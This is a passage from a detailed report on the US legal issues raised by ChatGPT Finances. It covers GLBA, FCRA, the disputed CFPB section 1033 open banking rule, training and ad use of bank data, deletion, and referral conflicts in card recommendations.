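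A less familiar part of the Privacy Rule could protect her more. A company that receives records from a financial institution under one of the rule's exceptions may generally use them only for the purpose that exception covers. In one of the rule's examples, a company that receives a customer list to process accounts may not use the list for its own marketing. This limit applies even to recipients that are not financial institutions, so OpenAI could not avoid it by using the grocery store argument to show that it isn't one.

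She linked her account to get help with her spending, but it is unclear whether she also authorized OpenAI to train on her bank records. OpenAI would argue that she agreed to its terms and left the training setting on. A critic would answer that ignoring a default is a poor substitute for telling a bank to release records for training. The critic's reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, though nobody has tested either argument on a chatbot.

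### Locks, logins and breaches

The Safeguards Rule is stricter and requires a covered company to put a qualified person in charge of security, assess its risks in writing, encrypt customer information, log who uses it, check its suppliers, and report to its board at least once a year. A company that doesn't monitor its systems continuously must also test them with a simulated attack every year and scan them for known weaknesses every six months.

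OpenAI may well do all of this already. Its *US privacy policy* (2026), which took effect in September, doesn't mention GLBA and commits the company only to "commercially reasonable" security measures. A regulator couldn't tell from that whether OpenAI meets the rule.

The FTC says covered companies must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code, for anyone who accesses customer information, unless the person in charge of security approves an equivalent in writing. OpenAI makes this optional for ChatGPT users. If "anyone" includes customers, as it appears to, OpenAI would have to require a second step from everyone who links an account or approve something equally secure. In 2017 TaxSlayer, an online tax service, settled FTC charges under both GLBA rules after attackers used stolen passwords to get into nearly 9,000 accounts.

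The rule protects "customer information", and the woman may not count as OpenAI's customer because she uses the free plan. One of the rule's examples of a customer is a person who gets financial advice "for a fee". However, the rule also protects records that other institutions provide about their own customers, and she is her bank's customer. OpenAI could argue that she provided the records herself, but they came from the bank through Plaid.

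Tom's Guide complained at launch that OpenAI had not said how it would protect users after a data breach. The Safeguards Rule requires a covered company to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without authorization. The rule doesn't require notice to the consumers themselves. State breach laws usually do, but many apply only if the leak includes particular items, such as a Social Security number or an account number with its password. ChatGPT doesn't receive full account numbers, so some states might not require notice if two years of someone's payments leaked.

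If OpenAI is not a financial institution, the Safeguards Rule doesn't apply to it. The CFPB's proposed open banking rule would have extended that rule to companies in this position (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023).

### Stricter law for the credit report

A user who links her Experian file gets stronger legal protection for that file than for her bank records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a company obtain a credit report only for a permitted purpose, such as following the consumer's written instructions. Those instructions also limit what the company may do with the report. If she authorizes OpenAI to show and explain her score, OpenAI can't decide on its own to use it to choose ads.

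She could also sue under the Act, which lets consumers recover $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proving a loss. In a class action, the total can be large. GLBA gives consumers no right to sue, so they have to rely on regulators to enforce it.

Bank records are a harder case. According to a footnote in the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information* (2000), the Act doesn't restrict a company that reports only its own dealings with a consumer, but it does restrict passing on information from other sources. The $180 payment is part of the bank's own dealings with the customer, but Plaid and OpenAI both got the record of it from another company.

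Handling bank data doesn't by itself make Plaid or OpenAI a credit bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that regularly assemble consumer information, for a fee, to supply reports that others use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. Plaid's subsidiary Plaid Check operates as a consumer reporting agency when it supplies reports to lenders. But when Plaid sends transactions to ChatGPT for a budget, nobody is using them to decide whether to lend.

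OpenAI plans to let users apply for credit cards through Intuit. If it sent a user's spending history to the card issuer to help the issuer decide, OpenAI would be doing much the same work as a credit bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would then require it to keep the data accurate and give the user a way to dispute mistakes. Those duties would apply alongside GLBA, since the Federal Trade Commission's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* notes that both laws can cover the same disclosure.

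### Training and advertising

Finances follows the user's general ChatGPT training setting, so a person who doesn't want OpenAI to train on her conversations has to opt out. Tom's Guide wrote that the launch announcement did not explain training, which was wrong about conversations but arguably right about the bank records themselves. In its privacy policy, OpenAI counts "data from connected services" as user content and says it may train on user content. On the Finances help page, however, it discusses only conversations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI may train on a payment that syncs from the bank but never comes up in a chat. Opting out should cover both conversations and bank records, because OpenAI offers the opt-out for all user content.

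Anthropic, by contrast, promised no ads and no training on financial conversations when it launched its own finance feature, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) also identifies privacy settings as a difference between the products. OpenAI could match Anthropic's promise without changing anything else about Finances.

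In October, OpenAI started to bring Finances to the Free and Go plans, the only ones with ads. OpenAI says that it never sells user data to advertisers and that they cannot see chats or memories. They receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. But according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, its system uses the current conversation to choose ads and, if the user has personalized ads switched on, can also draw on ChatGPT's personalized replies, past chats and memory.

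This gives bank data an indirect route into advertising. OpenAI doesn't say whether its ad system can read linked account data or financial memories, but even if it can't, it could get the same details from the chat. If the woman asks for a plan to pay off her cards and ChatGPT answers that she owes $8,000 at 27% interest, that reply becomes part of the conversation OpenAI uses to choose ads. Turning off personalization would stop OpenAI from using her other chats, but it would still choose ads to suit the current one.

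OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, naming personal health, mental health and politics, so a conversation about a user's therapy should have no ads. It doesn't name debt or money, and it lets some financial companies advertise if they meet its criteria. A budget that lists $180 for a psychologist alongside groceries and gas is harder to classify.

PPC Land (2026) reported that in April, OpenAI stated explicitly for the first time that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with marketing partners. The September policy keeps both provisions, describes the shared data as limited, and lets users opt out of sharing.

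### When a promise becomes enforceable

The FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, whether or not it is a financial institution. According to Security Magazine, the FTC can bring a case when practices such as a confusing privacy policy or a lack of reasonable security lead to a breach.

The most relevant precedent is the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app. Everalbum told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, it kept them and also used some customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the algorithms it had built with them. If OpenAI kept synced bank data after promising to delete it, or trained on the chats of people who had opted out, the FTC could seek a similar order, and having to delete a model would hurt OpenAI far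 more than most fines.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise, and it can only enforce what the company has promised. A company that openly reserves the right to train on financial chats therefore deceives nobody by doing it. Shannon Reid, the Osaic president who called ChatGPT unregulated, also told Cohen that AI tools are quick to ask for private information people should not give them. Reid's firm has an interest in the matter because it sells human advice, but the point is reasonable where the law leaves so much to a company's own terms.

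### Disconnecting is not the same as deleting

If the woman changes her mind, she can disconnect her bank. OpenAI and Plaid then delete the synced data within 30 days, though Plaid may keep some information as the law permits or requires.

Her chats and financial memories stay. To remove everything, she would have to delete the memories, find and delete each conversation that mentions her finances, and disconnect Experian separately if she had linked it. OpenAI says it normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal and security reasons, and for content it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from her account for training.

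A user can easily withdraw a data feed because it comes from one source and can be turned off in one place. But a conversation turns the data into new sentences. "You spent $540 on therapy this fall" appears nowhere in the bank's records, and it will stay in the user's chat history after the data on the three payments it summarizes is gone. OpenAI also can't look up that sentence in a trained model and erase it, because training spreads the influence of each text across the model's internal numbers.

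OpenAI could make this easier by offering to delete the chats that drew on a particular account when the user disconnects it. It may be able to identify those chats, since ChatGPT can already cite the financial data behind an answer. Currently, only temporary chats normally disappear by themselves, and they can't read linked accounts.

Under the Safeguards Rule, a covered company must dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legitimate business need or a legal duty to keep it. That might require OpenAI to delete old financial chats that it now keeps until the user deletes them. OpenAI would argue that showing people their own history is part of the service. That argument is reasonable for current users but much weaker for someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2026.

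Pasting a bank statement into ChatGPT is no safer than connecting the account through Plaid. There is no feed to disconnect later, and the statement may include the full account number, which Plaid withholds. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells users never to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs in a conversation.

### Can somebody else demand the chats?

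OpenAI says it may disclose personal data to meet a legal obligation and may keep data longer after a lawful subpoena.

A court has already overridden OpenAI's deletion practices once. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's ongoing obligation under the order ended that September. The court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who weren't parties to the case. Finances didn't exist at the time, but a similar order today could cover conversations containing bank data.

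In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side would more likely request chats from the user than from OpenAI. If a user were divorcing her husband, his lawyer could obtain her bank statements anyway, but the chats would also include her questions. A question like "How much could I move to my sister before I file?" would be more damaging than her bank balance. Conversations with a chatbot also lack the protection that conversations with a lawyer have. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his own case were not privileged.

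Copying records to ChatGPT may also weaken her protection from the government. Under the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, federal agencies generally need a subpoena, a warrant or her consent to get her records from a bank, and often have to notify her. That law covers banks, card issuers and similar lenders, but probably not OpenAI. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may protect her chats from the government and from private litigants who request them directly from OpenAI, but courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots.

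### How GLBA can cancel state rights

At least 19 states have general privacy laws that let residents see, correct or delete the data a company holds about them, and OpenAI tells users how to exercise these rights. But most of those laws exempt companies or data covered by GLBA, so a user could lose these rights if OpenAI counts as a financial institution under that law.

How much she would lose depends on the state. California exempts the data that GLBA covers, so its general privacy law might cover her chats about recipes but not her linked transactions. She could still sue over certain data breaches. California also has a separate financial privacy law that requires a financial institution to get a customer's consent before sharing information with unrelated companies. Virginia exempts the financial institution itself, so OpenAI could argue that, because it runs Finances, the state's privacy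 law doesn't apply to anything in ChatGPT. A court might well reject that argument, but the law's wording supports it.

OpenAI therefore has a reason to want GLBA status as well as reasons to avoid it. It would have to comply with the Safeguards Rule, which a company of its size can afford to do. But in some states it would be exempt from requirements to delete people's data or give them access to it on request, and GLBA has no equivalent requirements.

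A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would add some of the missing rights to GLBA. Financial institutions would have to limit the data they collect to what a product reasonably needs, customers could get copies, and former customers could request deletion, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). The bill would also override state financial privacy rules. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) wants Congress to require companies to get permission before sharing financial data and to leave stronger state laws in place. A companion bill, the SECURE Data Act, would set national privacy standards for other companies and exempt those that GLBA covers, as ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans unveil data privacy bills* (2026) reports. If both passed, which set of rules protects the $180 payment would depend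 on whether OpenAI is a financial institution.

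## Does a consumer have a right to send bank data to ChatGPT?

Federal privacy law allows a bank to send a customer's records to ChatGPT at her request, but no federal agency currently enforces a duty to do so. In 2010 Congress gave consumers a right to their own financial records. A 2024 CFPB rule extended this right to apps the consumer chooses, but a federal judge has barred the agency from enforcing the rule while it writes a new one. So ChatGPT gets bank data mainly because banks have agreed to supply it.

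### The right in the statute

Under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a provider of consumer financial services "shall make available to a consumer, upon request" the information it holds about its services to that consumer. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for that individual.

Someone who downloads their own transactions is clearly a consumer, and even the banks that sued over the CFPB's rule accept this. When Plaid requests the same transactions so that ChatGPT can read them, the bank's duty to share them depends on whether Plaid or OpenAI is the consumer's "representative". Congress didn't define that word, and it made the duty subject to CFPB rules, which the agency didn't finish until October 2024.

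### What the 2024 rule promised

The rule required banks to build a "developer interface", a connection for software rather than people, and to send a customer's data through it to any company the customer had properly authorized. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025), the rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets and some nonbanks. They would have to share balances, account terms, upcoming bills, 24 months of transactions, and the account and routing numbers that another company needs to start a payment.

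This would have improved the advice Finances gives. The rule covers account terms, including interest rates, which some banks now withhold. With those rates, ChatGPT would have been less likely to tell someone with two card debts to pay off the one with the lower rate first. Two years of transactions would also have shown expenses such as car insurance and holiday flights, which a budget based on 14 weeks can miss.

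But the CFPB limited the rule to credit cards and accounts under Regulation E, which are mostly checking, savings and prepaid accounts. The rule doesn't cover mortgages, car loans or student loans, and it probably doesn't cover most brokerage and retirement accounts. Even if fully enforced, it would therefore do little to help a user send ChatGPT her portfolio data, which raises the hardest questions under securities law.

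Banks could not charge for any of this, either to the customer or to the app.

In return, the app had to tell the customer who would receive her data and why, promise to follow the rule's limits, and get her express consent. That consent lasted a year at most, so someone who linked her checking account to ChatGPT on 10 November 2026 would have to renew it by 10 November 2027. Otherwise OpenAI would have to stop collecting her data, and generally stop using and keeping what it already had.

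### What would a chatbot "reasonably" need?

The most important condition, set out in the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, is that a company may collect, use and keep the data only as far as is "reasonably necessary to provide the consumer's requested product or service". Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data don't count as part of any other product.

Advertising is the easiest case. A user who asks for a budget hasn't asked for ads, so OpenAI could not use her linked account data to choose them. The harder part is the indirect route through ChatGPT's replies, since OpenAI uses the current conversation to choose ads. To be safe, OpenAI would have to keep ads out of any conversation that draws on linked accounts. (The word "other" leaves a small opening, because a company could in theory offer targeted ads as a product in their own right and get separate permission.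 It is hard to imagine many people signing up.)

It is less clear whether OpenAI may train models on the data, because the rule allows uses that are reasonably necessary to improve the product the consumer requested. Training a small model to stop Finances from counting transfers as spending would probably qualify. Training the next general GPT model on her card payments probably wouldn't, since she asked for help with her spending. OpenAI could argue that she requested all of ChatGPT, but she linked her account through a separately named feature for a stated purpose. The rule would also limit very little if a company could define the product as everything it sells.

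Plaid would face the same question, because the rule applies these limits to data aggregators too. The transaction-sorting model that Robinson describes is easier to justify than a general chatbot, because a Finances user is asking, in part, to have their payments sorted. But the model presumably also helps apps that the user has never used.

Whether the rule covers a financial memory depends on where the information came from. If a consumer tells ChatGPT that she wants to buy a car, the rule doesn't apply, because that isn't bank data. If ChatGPT saves the balance and interest rate from a linked card, keeping them seems reasonably necessary while she still uses Finances, but hard to justify after she disconnects the bank. At present, those memories stay until she deletes them. OpenAI might argue that a sentence ChatGPT wrote about her debt is no longer the bank's data. If that were right,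 the rule's limit on keeping data would be very easy to avoid, since chatbots routinely turn data into sentences.

None of these limits currently applies to OpenAI. They cover only companies that request data under the rule, so when the court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the banks' duties, consumers also lost the protection of the limits on apps.

### The lawsuit, and an agency that kept changing its mind

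Forcht Bank, which operates in Kentucky, sued the CFPB the day the agency finalized the rule. The Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued with it. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky describes what followed.

After the change of administration in January 2025, the court paused the case for a total of 90 days so the CFPB's new leaders could review the rule. It moved the compliance dates back by the same amount. The new leaders concluded that the rule was unlawful and asked the judge to strike it down. That left the Financial Technology Association (FTA), a trade group that had joined the case in May, as the rule's only defender in court.

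On 29 July the CFPB changed course again and asked the judge to pause the case while it worked on a new rule to replace the existing one. He paused it the same day. On 22 August the agency published a notice asking for comments on four issues: who can act for a consumer, who should pay for access, data security, and privacy.

But the compliance dates did not change. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the largest banks had until 30 June 2026 to comply, and the smallest covered banks until mid-2030. The banks went back to court and complained that they were spending money to comply with a rule the CFPB itself called unlawful.

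Judge Danny Reeves agreed on 29 October 2025. He found that the banks would probably succeed in showing that section 1033 doesn't extend to commercial apps, and that the CFPB had probably broken the law by considering the rule's security risks only one at a time. The banks also had a reasonable argument about the deadlines, because the rule relied on industry standards that might not exist in time. They could not recover their compliance costs from the government later. Reeves therefore barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it.

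This was a prediction about who would win, in a case where the agency had argued against its own rule. An appeals court that heard a full defense of the rule might well disagree, but that won't happen soon. On 30 March 2026 the Sixth Circuit put the appeals on hold while the CFPB works on a replacement rule, and told the banks to report on progress every 60 days, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB's open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026).

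The replacement has been slow. In January the CFPB dropped a plan for an interim rule that would have taken effect before the public could comment, according to CU Times' *CFPB shifts to full rulemaking for Section 1033 rewrite* (2026). By 6 August it had sent a proposal, whose contents were secret, to the White House office that reviews major regulations, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reports. Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing software to banks, reported in its guide *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026) that the proposal was still under review in October and that the usual 90-day review period would end in early November.

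Even a proposal published that week would not have changed the law by December. Publication opens a comment period, typically 60 days for a rule of this size, and the CFPB must then write a final version. So the judge's order still applies, and the CFPB could not enforce the first compliance date when it passed.

The order's reach is less clear. In his reasoning, Reeves wrote that the right course was to "temporarily stay the Rule", which sounds like a stay for everyone. But the formal order on the last page only bars the CFPB from enforcing it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that state attorneys general might therefore argue that they can enforce the rule themselves. That would matter most for the big national banks, because the Dodd-Frank Act lets states enforce CFPB rules, but not the Act itself, against them. Such a case would be bold, because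 the state would be relying on a rule that a federal judge thinks is probably unlawful and that the CFPB no longer defends.

### Is OpenAI anybody's representative?

The FTA gives "representative" its ordinary meaning, someone who acts on behalf of another. It adds that Congress told the CFPB to promote standard, machine-readable formats for this data, which suggests that Congress expected software, not only people, to read it.

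The banks answer that "representative" follows "agent" and "trustee" in a list, and that agents and trustees are fiduciaries, who owe loyalty to the person they act for. A company that deals with a customer at arm's length, for its own profit, owes no such duty, so they argue that it isn't a representative. Reeves found this persuasive because courts often interpret a vague word by the words listed with it. The only legislative history he found was a line in a Senate report about giving consumers access to "their own financial information".

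That argument is respectable but not decisive. If every representative had to be much like an agent, Congress had little reason to add the word "representative", though it may have had guardians and executors in mind. The machine-readable formats are also hard to explain under the banks' reading. A customer could download such a file and upload it to an app herself, but it seems unlikely that Congress wanted to standardize files for that purpose.

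OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, presumably to avoid an investment adviser's duties. On Reeves's reading, that statement also weakens OpenAI's claim to the data. A human financial planner with a signed client agreement could probably demand the woman's bank records on her behalf, but OpenAI could not. PortfolioPilot, the registered AI adviser that accepts it is a fiduciary, would also have a stronger claim than OpenAI.

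There may be a way around this, because an agent's duties extend only as far as the job. Someone who collects a parcel for a neighbor has no duty to look after the neighbor's pension. Similarly, OpenAI could agree to act as a user's agent only for fetching her records, without becoming a fiduciary for the advice it then gives. But an agent generally may not use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes without consent, so OpenAI would need the user's consent to train on the records or use them to choose ads.

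Such an arrangement would answer much of the banks' objection, because the agent would have promised not to monetize the data without the consumer's consent. The Consumer Bankers Association argued in comments to the CFPB that apps and aggregators are not representatives because their relationship with the consumer is a business one, "often premised on monetizing that consumer's data". Plaid would need to make a similar promise or act purely as OpenAI's subcontractor.

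The CFPB has asked the public whether representatives must have fiduciary duties and how limiting access would affect competition, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. A narrow definition of "representative" wouldn't end open banking rules altogether. Agents, trustees and some representatives would still have a right to the data, and banks would still need to know how to provide it, according to JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray*.

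### May a bank charge for it?

The 2024 rule said no. Section 1033 itself doesn't mention fees, and each side thinks this silence helps it.

The FTA argues that "shall make available" should be read literally, so a bank that demands payment first is adding a condition Congress left out. Banks reply that Congress would have had to say clearly that they must build an expensive service for other companies and provide it for free. According to the court, the CFPB accepted that complying could cost banks up to $47 million a year. The agency now agrees with the banks that it had no power to ban fees. Reeves described both arguments but did not decide the fee question separately, so there is still no ruling on whether section 1033 allows a bank to charge.

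The practical argument for banning data-access fees is stronger than the argument from the statute's text. Banks compete with many of the apps that want their data, and a bank that sets its own fee can charge enough to drive out a rival. The CFPB said it asked for a workable definition of a reasonable fee and nobody offered one. But a ban also affects how apps behave, because an app that gets data for free has no financial reason to make fewer requests.

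JPMorgan Chase made roughly this complaint in 2025. It reportedly told aggregators that it would start charging them, with the highest fees for companies focused on payments. According to the Congressional Research Service, part of its reasoning was that much of the traffic came from apps refreshing data in the background under a permission the customer had given only once, when opening the account. In September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced a new agreement that "includes a pricing structure". They did not announce the prices, but said the deal would not affect Plaid's existing agreements and pricing with its own customers.

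An invented price shows how bank fees could affect Finances. Suppose banks charged one cent per request, and ChatGPT refreshed a user's three linked accounts four times a day. Those 4,380 requests would cost $43.80 a year. That would matter little to OpenAI for a user paying $200 a month for Pro, but it would have to earn the money back from ads for a user on the Free plan. If ChatGPT instead refreshed the accounts only when the user asked about money, and that happened twice a week, the annual cost would fall to $3.12.

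The CFPB may be looking for a compromise along these lines. In June, Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the agency intended to drop the total ban on fees and let banks charge after a set number of free requests. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) repeated this in August but noted that the exact terms were unknown. If the first 500 requests a year were free, the user who asks twice a week would cost OpenAI nothing, and the user whose data is constantly refreshed would cost it $38.80. A threshold like that would push OpenAI to stop refreshing data that nobody looks at. It would also raise the cost of watching an account for trouble, one of the more useful things a financial assistant could do.

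The dispute over payments matters less for Finances than for other products. JPMorgan and the Bank Policy Institute had warned that the rule would encourage payments straight from bank accounts, which may come with weaker consumer protections. Such payments would also reduce JPMorgan's income, because banks earn fees when people pay by card. Finances can't make payments, so these concerns give banks little reason to charge it the highest rate, though they might treat ChatGPT Wallet differently.

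### Access without a right

By 2024, before any bank had to comply with the rule, at least 100 million Americans had let outside companies read their financial data. The legal basis was, and still is, a GLBA exception that lets a bank share a customer's records when the customer consents or directs it to. The exception allows a bank to send that data to ChatGPT but does not require it to. The data can get there by any of three routes.

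| Route | How it works | Can the bank stop it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank interface | She signs in with her bank, which sends data to the aggregator | Yes, unless its contract says otherwise | The bank decides what to share, and may charge |
| Screen scraping | She gives the aggregator her bank password, and software logs in as her and copies what it finds | It can try to block the software | Another company has her password |
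| Upload | She downloads a statement and gives it to ChatGPT | Hardly, since she is entitled to her own records | Out of date the next day, and may show her full account number |

Private contracts govern most of the first route. Banks and aggregators negotiate liability, insurance, audit rights, and the price of the data. This helps explain why Finances shows a user every transaction from one bank and only a balance from another. The terms on which ChatGPT receives her data may also depend partly on a contract that she has never seen and that OpenAI isn't a party to.

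A contract between a bank and an app could protect a consumer better than the law does. For example, nothing obvious stops a bank from forbidding apps to train models on its customers' records. But the bank could also demand terms that benefit only itself, and the consumer would have no say in either case.

Most large banks have their own interfaces, but small banks often find them expensive to build, so scraping remains common. In 2024 the CFPB declined to ban scraping, which was one of the four security problems that the banks raised in Kentucky. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would require aggregators to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, but it would prevent banks from blocking scraping for customers who hadn't opted out.

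If a bank refused to deal with ChatGPT, its customer could do little. The CFPB can't enforce the rule, and courts have generally read the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which contains section 1033, as giving individuals no right to sue. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in financial technology, has joined two fintech trade groups in arguing that the statute forbids data fees like JPMorgan's even without a rule. A bank would point out that Congress made the duty to provide data subject to the CFPB's rules, and that the CFPB has none it can enforce.

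So far, most banks haven't wanted to refuse. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*, published on 1 April 2026, the original date of the first deadline, reported that many had made data-sharing deals because customers wanted them and because the deals replace scraping, while others had stalled. A bank that cut off ChatGPT would annoy customers, who could move their money to a bank that hadn't. The risk of losing them may currently protect access better than the rule does.

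### Should an AI company be treated differently?

In late October, CBS News' *Banks raise concerns as consumers give AI access to financial accounts* (2026) reported that banks are worried as more customers connect AI tools to their accounts. The banks' case in Kentucky was about apps in general, but most of it also applies to AI tools.

The strongest objection concerns who pays after a theft. The 2024 rule left existing law on fraud liability in place, and that law often requires a bank to reimburse a customer for transfers she didn't authorize. If criminals learned enough from her ChatGPT account to trick her bank, the bank could bear the loss for a failure it couldn't prevent. A ChatGPT account linked to five institutions is also a more attractive target than an account at any one of them, particularly if it holds years of conversations about the owner's life.

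Finances is less dangerous than many other apps in one respect, since ChatGPT doesn't receive full account numbers and can't move money in linked accounts. The banks' complaint about sharing payment details is therefore a weak objection to Finances. Their complaint about vetting is stronger. They told the court that the rule made them responsible for checking the companies that ask for data, but let them refuse only in narrow circumstances. A bank can inspect an aggregator's security, but it is much harder to check what a chatbot might do with a record after reading it.

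The banks are concerned about competitors as well as customers. In December, PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) described companies, including a major US financial services firm, that had refused AI developers' requests for proprietary data because they feared helping to train a future rival. Section 1033 is meant for different data, such as a customer's list of card payments. A bank's records of how it decides on loans belong to the bank, and the section has an exception for confidential commercial information. But a bank that sees OpenAI as a rival when asked for its own data will probably see it the same way when customers want to share theirs.

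Plaid and OpenAI mostly argue that sharing bank data is useful and that customers choose to do it. OpenAI's product lead, Ty Geri, quoted by Robinson, says that people struggle to see their whole financial position because the information is scattered across apps, accounts and spreadsheets. Robinson adds that customers choose what to share and which apps can see it, and can change their minds through Plaid's website. This is a good reply to a bank that claims to know better than its customers, but a weaker one to concerns about what happens after the data is shared, because switching off a connection doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already saved.

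Refusing access also has risks. A customer who can't connect her account can still upload statements that show her full account number, or give her password to a less careful app. If a bank's real concern is security, an interface it controls is safer than either.

Consumer Reports asked the CFPB to keep access free and strengthen privacy and security, according to Particle.news' *CFPB Weighs Fees as Final Comments Land on Open Banking Rule*. Its request is close to what the 2024 rule attempted, but it conflicts with the interests of both banks and apps. Banks want to charge for access, and apps would benefit if the CFPB loosened the limits on how they reuse data, which it may do. The new rule could well give both industries what they want and leave consumers with expensive access and weak privacy.

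Companion bills in the New York legislature, introduced in March 2026 and still in committee in October, would ban data access fees and limit apps to the data they reasonably need, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The bills would cover all consumer financial products, not just cards and checking accounts, so they would include much of the debt that the federal rule leaves out. Banks would probably argue that federal banking law overrides a state ban on fees.

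The federal rule is likely to end up back in court. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either the banks or the fintech companies to sue, depending on how the rule treats fees. If a bank cuts off ChatGPT in the meantime, its customers can complain, upload their statements or move to another bank.

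## Who pays for the recommendations, and does the law require disclosure?

A bank that sends a customer's records to ChatGPT may also want ChatGPT to recommend its credit card, and may be willing to pay for it. US law requires investment advisers to disclose such payments to clients, but it places no such general duty on companies that recommend credit cards. Such a company can still break the law if it takes a commission and lets people believe its advice is neutral.

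There is no public evidence that anyone pays OpenAI for what ChatGPT recommends in Finances. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers, and its launch and help pages for Finances don't mention referral fees. But the company already sells ads below ChatGPT's answers, and it plans to let users apply for credit cards inside the chat, a business that usually runs on commissions. The audience is large, with nearly one in four consumers having used AI to manage money in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice*.

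### Subscriptions, ads and partners

A Plus subscriber pays OpenAI the same amount whichever card she picks, so subscriptions cause little conflict. OpenAI does want her to keep subscribing, though. If a Pro user asks where to cut spending, canceling a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan would save $2,400 a year, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer other suggestions. (The user in its launch demonstration spent about $420 on subscriptions and bills in 14 weeks. Three months of Pro, then the only plan with Finances, would have cost $600.)

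ChatGPT shows ads on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI labels the ads and puts them below ChatGPT's reply. They run on separate systems from the chat model, which doesn't receive them by default.

*Ads in ChatGPT the basics* describes how OpenAI picks each ad, with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a card issuer bids $10 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a budgeting app bids $4 with a relevance of 0.9. The issuer wins by 5 to 3.6 and pays $7.20 a click. The app is more relevant, but the issuer bids more because a new cardholder is worth more to it than a new user is to the app. This kind of auction tends to favor companies that make a lot of money from each customer, though the ads it selects aren't advice.

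OpenAI has become more willing to show ads near financial questions. When it started testing ads in February, it kept them away from "sensitive or regulated topics" (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*). In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). In May, Sheena reported ads from Robinhood, a brokerage app, and BestMoney, a comparison site, in *OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*. In Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, an OpenAI spokesperson described the approach as limited and gave the example of recommending a budgeting tool after a broad financial question.

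The November version of the policies lets OpenAI approve US ads for credit cards, deposit accounts, mortgages, personal loans, brokerages and financial planning case by case. It bans ads for credit repair and debt settlement, and keeps all ads out of conversations that reveal "serious financial hardship". A user who asks which savings account pays the most could therefore see a bank's ad, but a user who says they are three months behind on rent should not. Ads could be allowed or barred when a user asks "What's a practical plan to pay down my credit card debt?", one of OpenAI's own sample questions for Finances, depending on whether the question counts as revealing serious hardship.

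Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that the February announcement still contained the stricter promise. The FTC might call that deceptive. OpenAI could reply that its examples of regulated topics were health, mental health and politics, not finance, and that anyone can read the current rules.

Intuit is a different kind of partner because it could help a user complete a purchase. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described a user who gets a credit card recommendation, checks her odds of approval and submits an application, "powered by Intuit" and without leaving ChatGPT. This feature is still only planned, and OpenAI's November help page for Finances doesn't mention Intuit. In November 2025, Intuit announced a multi-year deal with OpenAI worth more than $100 million. Intuit also owns Credit Karma, which earns money from lenders when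 its users take out cards and loans.

Experian, which supplies the credit reports in Finances, is also building a financial marketplace inside ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026). Neither Experian nor OpenAI appears to have said whether they will share any fees from it.

A partner could bias a recommendation even if OpenAI earned nothing from it. If a marketplace lists only cards whose issuers pay to appear, ChatGPT could compare those cards fairly and still never mention a better one that isn't listed.

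### Two credit cards and a $200 commission

Suppose a user puts $24,000 a year on her credit card, including $9,000 at restaurants and supermarkets, and always pays the balance in full. The Plain card pays 2% back on everything and has no annual fee, so it would earn her $480 a year. The Dining card pays 3% at restaurants and supermarkets and 1% elsewhere, with a $95 annual fee, so it would earn her $325 after the fee. The Plain card is better for her by $155 a year.

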